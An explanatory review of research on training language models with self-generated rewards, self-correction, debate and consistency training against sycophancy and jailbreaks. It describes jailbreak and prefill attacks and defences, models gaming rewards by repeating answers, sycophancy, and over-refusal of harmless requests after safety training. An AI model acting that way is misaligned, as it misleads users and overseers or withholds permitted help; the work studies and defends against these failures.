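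A token-entropy reward gave 16.6% accuracy on LiveCodeBench at step 30, compared with 15.4% at step 100 for training with real test cases. Accuracy then levelled off or declined under all four confidence rewards, and self-certainty did worst, falling to 9.3% by step 200. The average response under these rewards shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100, compared with about 5,300 under ground-truth rewards. Repetition increased even though the responses were shorter.

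He and colleagues expected that averaging over the length of a response would reduce the incentive to be brief. Jin and colleagues used four rewards that all averaged this way, and responses still became more than 85% shorter. Averaging removes the automatic penalty for each extra token, but a short response without difficult reasoning can still have higher average confidence than a long one that works through the problem.

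The rewards also became less informative during training. Jin and colleagues compared the model's confidence in correct and incorrect programs. After training on self-certainty, the model was more confident in both, and its confidence scores for the two groups overlapped more than after training on test cases. The reward still favoured higher confidence, although it was now weaker evidence that a program worked.

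Stopping early avoided most of the harm. When the researchers switched from self-certainty to ground-truth rewards at step 50, accuracy reached 15.1% after another 40 steps, about the same as with ground-truth training from the start. When they switched at step 105, accuracy reached only 12.0%. However, a model trained on token entropy for 105 steps recovered to 14.8%.

Training on 279 test problems delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Responses began to get much shorter around step 70, and with self-certainty as the reward, accuracy on those problems fell from 16% to 10%. Small training sets protect against the decline under majority voting, but they may not under confidence rewards. Majority voting gives responses with the same answer equal rewards, but their confidence scores still differ slightly, and GRPO turns even small differences into full-sized advantages when it divides by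 the standard deviation.

These runs help explain why Zhao and colleagues could report good programming results for self-certainty. They trained their model on mathematics, and their comparison used one training run, measured before any long decline. Across the studies, rewarding confidence can help briefly, but how long the benefit lasts depends on the model, the settings and the task.

### Using collapse to predict gains from ordinary training

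Developers who want to train a model with ground-truth rewards often have several candidates, and trying them all is expensive. He et al. propose choosing among them by training each on majority-vote rewards and recording its model collapse step, the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. The later a model collapses, the more it should gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with ground-truth rewards.

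An average reward accuracy below 1% means that the model gives nearly unanimous wrong answers to almost every problem. Suppose three of eight responses to a problem give the same wrong answer, which becomes the majority answer, and the other five give different wrong answers. Those five correctly get a reward of 0, so reward accuracy on this problem is still 5/8. If all eight give the same wrong answer, it is zero.

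The researchers measured this step for seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. They then trained each model for one pass through DAPO with correct answers and recorded its improvement on AIME 2024. They describe the correlation between the step and the improvement as strong. The step also predicted improvement better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, which measures how many problems a model can solve occasionally but not reliably. Pass@k is particularly weak on multiple-choice questions, because 256 guesses will almost certainly include the right option.

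Small mini-batches make the test faster because the models collapse sooner, and the ranking of the models stayed roughly the same. With mini-batches of one question, the seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps, or 662 in total. At 32 questions per step, eight responses per question and 7,000 tokens per response, this is about 1.19 billion tokens. Full training of all seven models takes about 6.66 billion, or 5.6 times as many.

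The saving is real, but the evidence for the prediction is limited. Three models collapsed by step 22 and the other four lasted past step 110, so the correlation could come mostly from the gap between these two groups. In that case, the test would help rule out bad candidates but wouldn't show which of the good ones is best. He et al. also list the test as needing no correct answers. The training needs none, but they define the collapse step using reward accuracy, which compares the votes with correct answers, so finding that step still requires some labelled problems.

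Model size could also distort the ranking. In the same study, Qwen3-4B collapsed before Qwen3-1.7B, so a developer who went by the collapse step alone would choose the smaller model, even if the larger one gained more from training with correct answers.

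## Rewarding agreement between rounds of reasoning

In majority-vote training, the model writes each response without seeing the others. Other methods let a model read its earlier answer before answering again, or score its output against that of an earlier version of the model. Agreement is then much easier, because the model can repeat the earlier output.

Suppose a model's first answers are right 60% of the time. It then revises them, correcting 20% of the wrong answers and spoiling 5% of the right ones. The corrections add 8 percentage points (20% of 40%) and the spoiled answers subtract 3 (5% of 60%), so final accuracy is 65%. Now suppose training gives a reward of 1 whenever the final answer matches the first. The model loses the reward for any change, even a correction, so it gets the most reward by never changing an answer, and accuracy falls back to 60%.

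Less revision isn't always worse, however. Revision raises accuracy only if

(1 − a) × r > a × s

where a is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers repaired, and s is the share of right answers spoiled. If the first answers were right 90% of the time, the same rates would add 2 points and cost 4.5, lowering accuracy to 87.5%. So when a model starts changing its answers less often, it may have become better at recognizing right answers, or it may have stopped checking.

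### Self-correction without feedback

Early studies reported that language models could improve their answers by criticizing them, but some gave the model information about the correct answer during revision. Others used weak prompts for the first attempt, which left more room for improvement. Huang, Chen and colleagues removed outside feedback in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) and found that models struggled to correct their reasoning. Accuracy sometimes fell after revision.

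Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, measured the problem in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They had the model answer each MATH problem, then told it to fix any error without saying whether there was one. The last two columns of the table show shares of all problems.

| Method | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
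|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Prompting for self-criticism | 52.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right–right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Before fine-tuning, the model corrected about 10% of its wrong answers and changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones. Fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right solutions made it spoil fewer right answers, but it corrected few additional wrong ones. After training on pairs of two right solutions, which were meant to teach it to leave correct work alone, the model neither corrected any wrong answers nor spoiled any right ones.

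Reinforcement learning with ground-truth rewards had a similar result. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them didn't grow, and before long the model rarely changed its answer. Kumar and colleagues point out that the model can earn the same reward on the training problems by learning to correct its mistakes or by learning to solve those problems at the first attempt and then repeat the answer. Only the ability to correct mistakes would help on new problems where the first attempt fails.

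### SCoRe's reward for improvement

Kumar and colleagues' own method, SCoRe, works in two stages, both of which use correct answers. The first stage rewards a correct second attempt while a strong penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. This gives the model practice at revising before it can improve its first attempts. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress, so that the second attempt earns

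r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 2, repairing a wrong answer earns 3, repeating a right one earns 1, leaving a wrong answer wrong earns 0, and spoiling a right one earns −2.

The bonus could reward a model for making its first attempts worse. The total reward for both attempts is (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂, so with α = 2, a wrong attempt followed by a right one earns 3, while two right attempts earn only 2. The model doesn't seem to have done this, since its first-attempt accuracy rose by 7.4 points. A penalty for moving away from the starting model may have helped prevent it.

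After training, accuracy rose by 4.4 points between attempts, whereas before training it had fallen by 11.2. The rise was 2.6 points without the bonus and 2.2 without the first stage. Most of the improvement on MATH came from the model changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The share of problems where it did this fell by 14.4 points, while the share where it corrected a wrong answer rose by only 1.2. The programming results are better evidence that the training teaches models to correct their mistakes. On HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, SCoRe raised the share of problems where Gemini 1.0 Pro corrected a wrong answer from 7.9% to 15.2%.

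Revision also complemented voting. With 32 responses per MATH problem, voting over independent samples raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Using half of the responses as first attempts and half as revisions of them raised it by 10.5 points.

### How often reflection changes an answer

More recent reasoning models check their work without a separate instruction, often by continuing to examine an answer after reaching it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this in eight such models, using 3,427 responses from each to problems from five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model marked each point where a response reached a possible answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of these marks. The researchers then compared each answer with the next one in the same response.

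Over 90% of these reflections ended on the same answer as before, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

These percentages make reflection look less useful than it is. Capable models have many right answers, which reflection should leave unchanged. The study also counts each reflection separately, so a response that confirms its answer five times contributes five confirmations. The gain in final accuracy is a fairer measure, and it is small but positive for all eight models.

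Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from examples that contain reflections. They made six training sets by cutting long solutions after the first appearance of an answer, after the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned two models on each set, using the same number of training tokens. Models trained on the longest version were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and better corrections for 0.3. The models therefore mostly learned to solve problems on the first attempt, perhaps because each long example shows several routes to the same answer.

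### Rewarding repairs and penalizing harm

*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Han, Di and colleagues, 2026) divides a response into an answer, a critique that ends in a verdict of true or false, and, if the verdict is false, a revision. The model first learns this format from examples with critiques written by stronger models. Reinforcement learning then trains the answer and the verdict, and a later stage trains the revision.

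The revision reward is highest when the model corrects a wrong answer. A failed correction gets a mild penalty, rewriting a correct answer that stays correct gets a larger one, and making a correct answer wrong gets the largest. Not revising gets zero. If a successful correction gets 1 and a failed one gets −0.2, revising a wrong answer has a positive expected revision reward when the chance of success is above one in six. A separate reward for final accuracy lowers that threshold.

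The method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 43.6% to 48.0%, compared with 46.6% for ordinary GRPO. Its lead over GRPO was 0.7 points on a smaller Qwen model and 2.6 on Llama 3.1 8B. Some of that lead may come from the stronger models' examples, since fine-tuning on long solutions before GRPO closed most of the gap on Llama. Merely prompting Llama to criticize and revise its work cut its average from 24.7% to 8.6%.

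Jiao, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *ThinkTwice* that a model can learn to revise without a special reward for repairs. Their method alternates between training the model to solve a batch of problems and training it to improve one of its own solutions to each. Both steps use the same ground-truth reward. The table shows pass@4 for Qwen3-4B on AIME.

| Training | First solutions | After one revision |
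|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 45.3% |
| GRPO | 39.1% | 48.9% |
| ThinkTwice | 44.1% | 60.4% |

Revision added 16 points before training, 10 after GRPO and 16 after ThinkTwice. Early in ThinkTwice training, the revisions mostly corrected errors, and later they mostly preserved correct answers. ThinkTwice's reward resembles the one that failed to teach Gemini to revise. The starting model may explain the difference, because a model whose revisions usually help gets rewarded for making them. Qwen3-4B already benefited from revising, whereas Gemini 1.5 Flash lost accuracy.

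### Agreement after a debate

In a debate between copies of a model, each copy answers a question, reads the others' responses and answers again. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, use the final majority as a pseudo-label, in a method called Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA). Their debates had three copies and two rounds. The researchers tried fine-tuning on the majority's responses and GRPO with the majority-vote reward, but training on comparisons usually worked better. One such version minimizes the average of

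−log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here y⁺ is a response that ends with the majority answer, and y⁻ is one that doesn't. π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and starting models give to a response, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more probable relative to y⁻ under the current model.

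The table shows the accuracy of single responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 67.8% |
| Majority-vote reward, no debate | 43.5% | 54.3% |
| Pairs chosen by vote, no debate | 39.7% | 80.7% |
| Pairs chosen by vote after debate | 53.1% | 86.0% |

Pairs chosen after a debate also beat pairs chosen from the first answers for the three other models. They did about as well as pairs chosen using correct answers. A 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 53.2% on MATH with the debate pairs and 53.6% with the pairs chosen using correct answers.

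The three copies of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model also agreed more often after training. Their debates on GSM8K questions ended unanimously 13.4% of the time before training and 43.4% after, while the share of debates with no two matching answers fell from 45.6% to 19.8%. Some of this change came from finishing responses within the 256-token limit, since the share without a readable answer dropped from 13.8% to 0.6%.

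The token limit also makes the accuracy gains hard to interpret. With 256 tokens, training on three datasets raised the smaller Llama's accuracy by 21.2 points on MATH and 10.8 on GSM8K. When Samanta and colleagues allowed 512 tokens at test time, training raised accuracy on MATH by 6.4 points and lowered it on GSM8K by 0.2. Without this training, the longer limit alone raised the model's accuracy on MATH from 32.0% to 60.8%. Training seems to have taught this model largely to be brief, although the researchers' breakdown attributes nearly all of its gains to better reasoning. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen model kept most of its gains at the longer limit.

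One debate from the study shows how agreement can preserve an error. In the problem, a car uses 4 gallons to travel 100 miles and has a 12-gallon tank, so a full tank lasts 300 miles. Two of the three copies answered 48 and one answered 300. After reading the others' work, one of the mistaken copies expressed confidence in 48, and the majority stayed at 48. Training on this debate would make the correct solution less probable. The second round adds information only if a copy can recognize better reasoning. If the copies just adopt the most common answer, a two-to-one vote becomes unanimous without any new evidence.

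### Agreement with earlier stages of training

A training method can also compare the model with an earlier version of itself, as temporal ensembling does for image classifiers. *CREAM* (2024) does this for self-rewarding language models, which write several responses to a prompt, rank them, train on the rankings and repeat. It compares the current model's ranking with the previous version's and weakens the training signal when the two rankings disagree.

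On five question-answering and mathematics benchmarks, a Llama 3 model started at an average accuracy of 80.2%. Ordinary self-rewarding raised this to 81.0% after one round, but it fell to 80.7% after the second. With *CREAM*, the average rose to 81.7% and then 83.4%. Comparing rankings over time seems to have removed some unreliable preferences, though it can't detect a bias that both versions of the model share.

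Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, use past judgements to form the label itself. They train a model to compare two responses, A and B, by writing a critique and a verdict. The verdict counts as −1 for A and +1 for B. For each pair of responses, the pseudo-label is the sign of

average of the current verdicts + average of the past pseudo-labels

A verdict or label for A counts as −1, and one for B counts as +1. If five of eight current verdicts favour A, their average is −0.25. If three of four past labels favoured B, their average is +0.5. The sum is positive, so the label is B, even though most current verdicts favour A. If the sum is zero, the label is zero and the pair gives no reward. Otherwise, each verdict gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it contradicts it. A critique gets another 0.1 if its verdict matches the label and its content is among the most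 similar to the other critiques.

When every past label for a pair favours B, their average is +1, and even eight current verdicts for A can only cancel it. The label therefore can't switch to A in that round, whether B is right and the current samples were unlucky or B is wrong. This means early mistakes can persist, although Liang and colleagues expect them to matter less as labels accumulate.

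The table gives average scores on five benchmarks of preference judgements.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Human labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| Current and past verdicts | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| The same, plus the critique reward | 71.0 | 73.5 |

Adding the past verdicts improved on the majority vote by 0.8 and 0.5 points. The full method also beat training on human labels. However, people often disagree about which response is better, so those labels are a weaker standard than the answer to a mathematics problem.

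### Passes inside a looped model

A looped language model applies the same block of layers several times before choosing each token. Researchers can read a prediction after every pass, so they can compare rounds of computation that produce no text.

Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi (2026), in *LoopFormer*, train such a model to work with different numbers of passes. Their loss is

prediction loss of the full run + 0.1 × prediction loss of a shorter run + 0.1 × ‖h_full − h_short‖²

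where h_full and h_short are the final internal states of the two runs. Training treats h_full as a fixed target in the last term, so the shorter run moves toward the full one and not the reverse. The real next words in the training text enter both prediction losses and keep the two runs from agreeing on something useless.

Some newer methods drop the real text and let the deeper run teach the shallower one. The method LoopOPD, as Zhang (2026), in *The Teacher Is Already Inside*, describes it, minimizes

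average of KL( prediction after pass 2 ‖ frozen model's prediction after the last pass )

over text that the model generates from its second pass. *Practice Makes Fluent* (2026) trains the first pass toward the last in a similar way.

Chen, Elsdon and Goksen (2026), in *Learning from Recurrence*, instead had a 1-billion-parameter model write solutions with four passes per token, then trained the shared block to reproduce them in one pass. They did not filter the solutions for correctness. One-pass accuracy on GSM8K rose from 40.9% to 48.5%. Because every pass uses the same block, four-pass accuracy also rose, from 56.2% to 62.7%. Training on solutions written with one pass raised four-pass accuracy only to 59.3%, so about half of the gain depended on writing the solutions with four passes. When they trained the model through four passes on its own four-pass solutions, four-pass accuracy barely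 changed, reaching 56.9%. In a matched model that did not feed the input back in at every pass, training through one pass was no better than training through four.

Despite these gains, the extra passes rarely changed the most probable token, which stayed the same through all four passes at 95.6% of positions. When it did change, the new token had nearly always been among the first pass's top five, so the extra passes mostly re-ranked options the model already favoured. However, even a few different tokens can change how the rest of a solution develops.

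The last pass has no deeper pass to learn from. If the target is its own frozen copy, the two predictions are identical at the start, the loss is zero and training changes nothing. Zhang's solution is to exaggerate the change between the first pass and the last. The target gives each token a probability proportional to

(probability after the last pass)^1.5 / (probability after the first pass)^0.5

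If two tokens start at 50% each and the last pass gives them 60% and 40%, the target is about 65% and 35%. On five mathematics benchmarks, the method raised the average accuracy of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 61.2% to 63.7%, compared with 62.3% for GRPO with correct answers. Each method had one training run, so the difference could partly be chance.

The target has to stay frozen. If each round of training reached the target and then computed a new one from the result, the favoured token in this example would be at 96% after five rounds and keep approaching 100%. Zhang proves that this process converges on whichever token gained most between the first and last passes, however improbable it was at first.

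All of these methods assume that later passes are better. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) tested this by counting how often later passes corrected a wrong first guess and how often they changed a right one to a wrong one. Which happened more often depended on the model's design and training. Two models trained with four passes became less accurate when they ran six. A majority vote over the passes never beat the best single pass, which is consistent with each pass depending strongly on the one before.

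### When stability is evidence

As with votes, an unchanged answer is evidence of correctness only if right answers survive revision more often than wrong ones. In the opening example, 95% of right answers survive revision, compared with at most 80% of wrong ones. If exactly 80% of wrong answers survive, an unchanged answer is right 64% of the time, slightly above the original 60%. If revision repaired 60% of the wrong answers, an unchanged answer would be right 78% of the time. Once training has taught the model never to revise, every answer survives, so an unchanged answer is right only 60% of the time.

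A model's internal state can also settle on a wrong answer. Analyses cited in *Solve the Loop* (2026) found that for most tokens, a looped model's state eventually stops changing. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) argues that settling goes with better answers when training has made the model's stable states good solutions. But *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found stable states that correspond to wrong answers in a model that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating its internal state. Some puzzles had both a right and a wrong stable state, and the model moved to whichever was closer to its starting point. It could stay at the wrong one for many steps before jumping to the right one, or never leave.

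Researchers can distinguish checking from copying by putting a known error into the earlier round and seeing whether it survives. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, inserted errors into models' written reasoning. A range of open-weight models often corrected them, including models without special training for long reasoning. But a model may catch planted errors more easily than its own. In Kumar and colleagues' programming tests, a model fine-tuned on pairs of wrong and right answers repaired another model's faulty programs almost as well as a model trained with SCoRe, with 59.8% correct compared with 60.6%. When the models revised their own programs, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell by 1.8 points, while the SCoRe-trained model's rose by 12.2.

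## Training for the same answer under altered prompts

Suppose a model answers D to a multiple-choice question, but switches to B when the user adds "I think it's B". Researchers call this tendency to side with the user sycophancy. A majority vote over the two prompts would be tied. Another group of methods trains the model to give its answer to the plain question even when the prompt includes the user's opinion. FixMatch similarly trained an image classifier to give a strongly altered photograph the label it predicted for a weakly altered version.

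The designer chooses the target by deciding that the user's opinion is irrelevant to the answer. This decision adds outside information to the training, although it doesn't supply the correct answer. It helps only if the opinion is in fact irrelevant and the model answers better without seeing it.

### Bias-augmented consistency training

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the basic method, known as BCT. It has three steps:

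1. Ask the model a question without a cue and save its response, including any written reasoning.
2. Add a cue that points to a randomly chosen option.
3. Fine-tune the model to write the saved response when it gets the question with the cue.

For a saved response with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

−Σ log π(yₜ | question with cue, earlier tokens of y), summed over the n tokens

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token. If the model gives the saved answer D a probability of 0.2 when the cue is present, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. At a probability of 0.8, it adds only 0.22.

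The saved response stays fixed during training, so the model can't reduce this loss by changing its answer to the plain question from D to B. If both answers could change, that switch would also remove the disagreement. The option suggested in each cue is chosen at random, because a model trained only on wrong cues could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such pairs, using only cues in which the user suggests an answer. They added 10,000 ordinary instructions, paired with the model's own responses, to preserve its general ability. They trained a control model on its own responses to the plain questions instead. The table shows, for new sets of questions, how much more often each model gave a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of two texts, it shows how often each model changed its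 answer.

| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| A worked example has the wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| A black square marks an option | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| The prompt contains a wrong argument | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two texts to compare | 51% | 48% | 49% |
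| Average of all eight cues not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

BCT nearly eliminated the effect of the trained cue and reduced the effect of most others. It barely reduced the effect of the order of two texts, for which no plain version of the prompt exists because the texts have to appear in some order. It also didn't make the model more consistent when the researchers reworded questions. The average entropy of its answers over ten wordings was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after, the same as for the control.

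The method is most useful where people would struggle to notice the cue's influence. GPT-3.5's reasoning almost never mentioned the cue, and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, 27.2% of its responses gave coherent reasoning for the wrong answer the cue suggested. BCT reduced this to 15.1%. Accuracy on plain questions fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, and the control showed a similar drop. But on tasks that require repeating a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%.

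### Matching the model's internal activity

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the same idea inside the model. For each token in a prompt, a language model keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer uses and adds to. The researchers first copied these numbers from the plain prompt into the model's run on the prompt with the cue. Without any training, Google's small Gemma 2 2B went from avoiding a suggested wrong answer 49% of the time to 86%. Copying the numbers at a single layer raised the rate only to 65%.

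Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model to produce these numbers itself. The loss is the average over layers l and tokens t of

‖h(t, l; prompt with cue) − h₀(t, l; plain prompt)‖²

where h is the internal state of the model in training and h₀ is that of the starting model. Like BCT's saved responses, h₀ stays fixed during training.

The average covers only the two prompts' shared ending. If the cue is a sentence before the question, the loss compares the states for the question and skips the added sentence. Matching every position had made the model's behaviour diverge. The loss also doesn't include a response, so ACT changes how the model processes the prompt without specifying what it should write.

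### Results on Gemini and Gemma

Irpan and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary fine-tuning on old responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the response to the plain prompt more probable relative to the response to the prompt with the cue. The table gives the share of MMLU questions on which each model avoided the suggested wrong answer, and its accuracy on the same test without cues.

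| Training | Gemini 2.5 Flash, avoided | Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy | Gemma 3 27B, avoided | Gemma 3 27B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 81.4% |
| Old responses | 81.4% | 66.4% | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| DPO | 73.0% | 89.6% | 72.5% | 82.9% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% | 79.5% | 82.3% |

On Gemma, both consistency methods raised avoidance by about 12 points without reducing accuracy. On Gemini, which already resisted most suggestions, BCT raised avoidance by three points, and ACT's gain of less than one point was within the margin of error. Training on old responses lowered Gemini's accuracy by 24 points, which is a strong argument for using the model's own current responses as targets.

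The researchers also trained the models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play. The target is the model's refusal of the plain request. The old responses came from Gemini 2.0 Flash this time. The first two columns show how often Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with harmful requests on two tests, and the last two show how often it answered harmless requests that look harmful.

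| Training | ClearHarm | WildguardTest | XSTest, harmless | WildJailbreak, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Old responses | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. Every target in this training set was a refusal, so the model may have partly learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding helpful responses to harmless requests would reduce this problem. Training on the old responses did better than BCT on one of the harmless tests, so fresh targets don't always help when the older model is nearly as capable.

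### Training on the responses the model actually writes

BCT's training text consists of responses that the model wrote without the cue. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models tend to memorize the surface forms of such fixed examples and then cope badly with new prompts. Their method, OPCT, has the model respond to the prompt with the cue at every step. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the teacher, reads the plain prompt and computes how probable it finds each token of that response. The training signal for token yₜ is

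δₜ = log π(yₜ | prompt with cue, earlier tokens) − log π₀(yₜ | plain prompt, earlier tokens)

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the teacher. Suppose the cue leads the model to answer B with a probability of 0.6, while the teacher gives B only 0.1. Then δ is +1.79, and training makes B less likely. If the model gives D a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.7, δ is −0.85, and training makes D more likely. The target is still fixed, but the model now gets corrections on its own mistakes.

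On average, three models gave the wrong answer suggested by the user 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after OPCT. Some of the remaining cases are questions the models would have got wrong anyway. The suggestion itself accounted for only 1% to 3% after OPCT.

Both methods stopped nearly all jailbreaks from a fixed set. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model. It succeeded on about 12% and 4% of harmful requests against two Qwen models trained with BCT, compared with 0% and 1% after OPCT. The BCT figures are uncertain because the paper's abstract gives an average defence rate of 87%, while its detailed results imply about 95%.

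OPCT also preserved general ability better than BCT did. In the sycophancy experiment, BCT lowered the scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while OPCT kept them within about seven points of where they started. Jailbreak training with BCT left the same model with single-digit accuracy on all three. Neither Chua and colleagues nor Irpan and colleagues saw such a severe drop with BCT, so this collapse may depend on the model or the settings. OPCT takes more compute, since the model has to write new responses throughout training.

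The target can also come from the longer prompt. In another experiment, the teacher's prompt included a safety fact, such as the warning that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, while the student saw only a request for a toddler's snack recipe. Training rewarded the student for mentioning the danger without being reminded of it. OPCT did better than fine-tuning on saved responses for two of three models and about the same for the third. Both prompts are legitimate here, but the designer prefers the answer to the one with more information.

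### Other internal targets and transfer between failures

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried two more internal targets in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. One method matches the directions of the MLP's internal activity on the two prompts, using a loss of 1 minus their cosine similarity. The other, attention consistency training, compares how each attention unit divides its attention among earlier tokens on the two prompts. On average over five models, the attention method left 2% of the original sycophancy effect, and the MLP method left 19%.

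The choice of target mattered more for other kinds of failure. In a prefill attack, someone writes the start of the model's response, such as "Yes, absolutely", and lets the model continue. BCT eliminated the effect of these attacks on harmful requests. The internal methods had almost nothing to train on, because a language model processes text from left to right and words added after the prompt can't change its states on the prompt. In another test, users repeatedly rejected the model's answers until its responses resembled distress. BCT nearly stopped this behaviour, while all three internal methods made it worse.

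Gautam and colleagues also tested whether training against one failure helps with others. The table shows results for Gemma 3 27B. Lower is better in every column.

| Training | Sycophancy, relative to the original | Harmful requests answered | Distress score, 0 to 10 | Extra compliance from prefills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Against sycophancy (MLP) | 4% | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
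| Against jailbreaks (BCT) | 42% | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Against distress (BCT) | 94% | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Jailbreak training more than halved sycophancy but didn't reduce compliance with harmful requests. This is odd because Irpan and colleagues used BCT to reduce the same model's compliance on ClearHarm from 76% to 11%. Training against distress had the most worrying side effect. It seems to have taught the model to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. These results come from one model and one method per row, so they are better evidence that training against one failure can reduce or worsen others than evidence of which failures are linked.

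### Consistency as a general training aim

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should train for such relationships directly. Standard training scores each response separately, but sycophancy only becomes visible when someone compares responses to related prompts. They use "self-consistency" for coherence across inputs in general, and define a function φ that scores prompts and responses together. It is −1 if the prompts have a specified relation and the responses lack the matching one, and 0 otherwise. One version of training then maximizes

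ordinary training objective + λ × average of φ

where λ sets how much consistency counts. For sycophancy, the relation between the prompts is that they ask the same thing but reveal different opinions, and the responses should mean the same. This score doesn't specify which response should change. BCT settles that by fixing one of them.

Pres and colleagues use "invariance" for a requirement that the answer stay the same and "equivariance" for a requirement that it change in a particular way. In the egg question, doubling the price should double the answer from $18 to $36. A model that leaves out the baking also passes this test, because its answer doubles from $26 to $52. But if the woman bakes with six eggs instead of four, the answer should drop from $18 to $14, and a model that still answers $26 fails. The designer's choice of relation therefore determines which mistakes training can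 correct.

The proposal also covers a model's descriptions of itself. When a model reports 70% confidence, it should be correct about 70% of the time, although checking this requires knowing the correct answers. Training can change either the descriptions or the behaviour to make the two match.

Pres and colleagues concede that a model can score well on consistency trivially, for example by giving responses so cautious that they never contradict each other. They therefore recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model can move from its starting point. They also acknowledge that their approach could just replace the difficulty of specifying good responses with the difficulty of specifying good relations between responses, but they argue that judging whether two responses agree is usually easier than writing a good one. They aim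 to correct particular inconsistencies rather than make models perfectly consistent, and they leave open how often consistency training makes a model too rigid for tasks where it should adapt to the context.

### When the plain answer is wrong

A fixed target preserves the model's mistakes along with its correct answers. If the model answers C to a plain question whose correct answer is D, BCT trains it to keep answering C even when the user suggests D.

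In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Only 45% of Gemma's saved answers and 53% of Llama's were correct. The cue named the correct option on 239 questions, but Gemma's saved answer disagreed with it on 144 of them (60%), so Gemma was trained to reject a correct suggestion in those cases.

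For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only requests that the original model refused in their plain form. They warn that without such a filter, the method could make a model consistently unsafe. Someone has to judge the plain responses, so the training isn't entirely unsupervised. Filtering is also harder when the model shows the flaw on plain prompts. Africa and Mani found that consistency training can amplify sycophancy in models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

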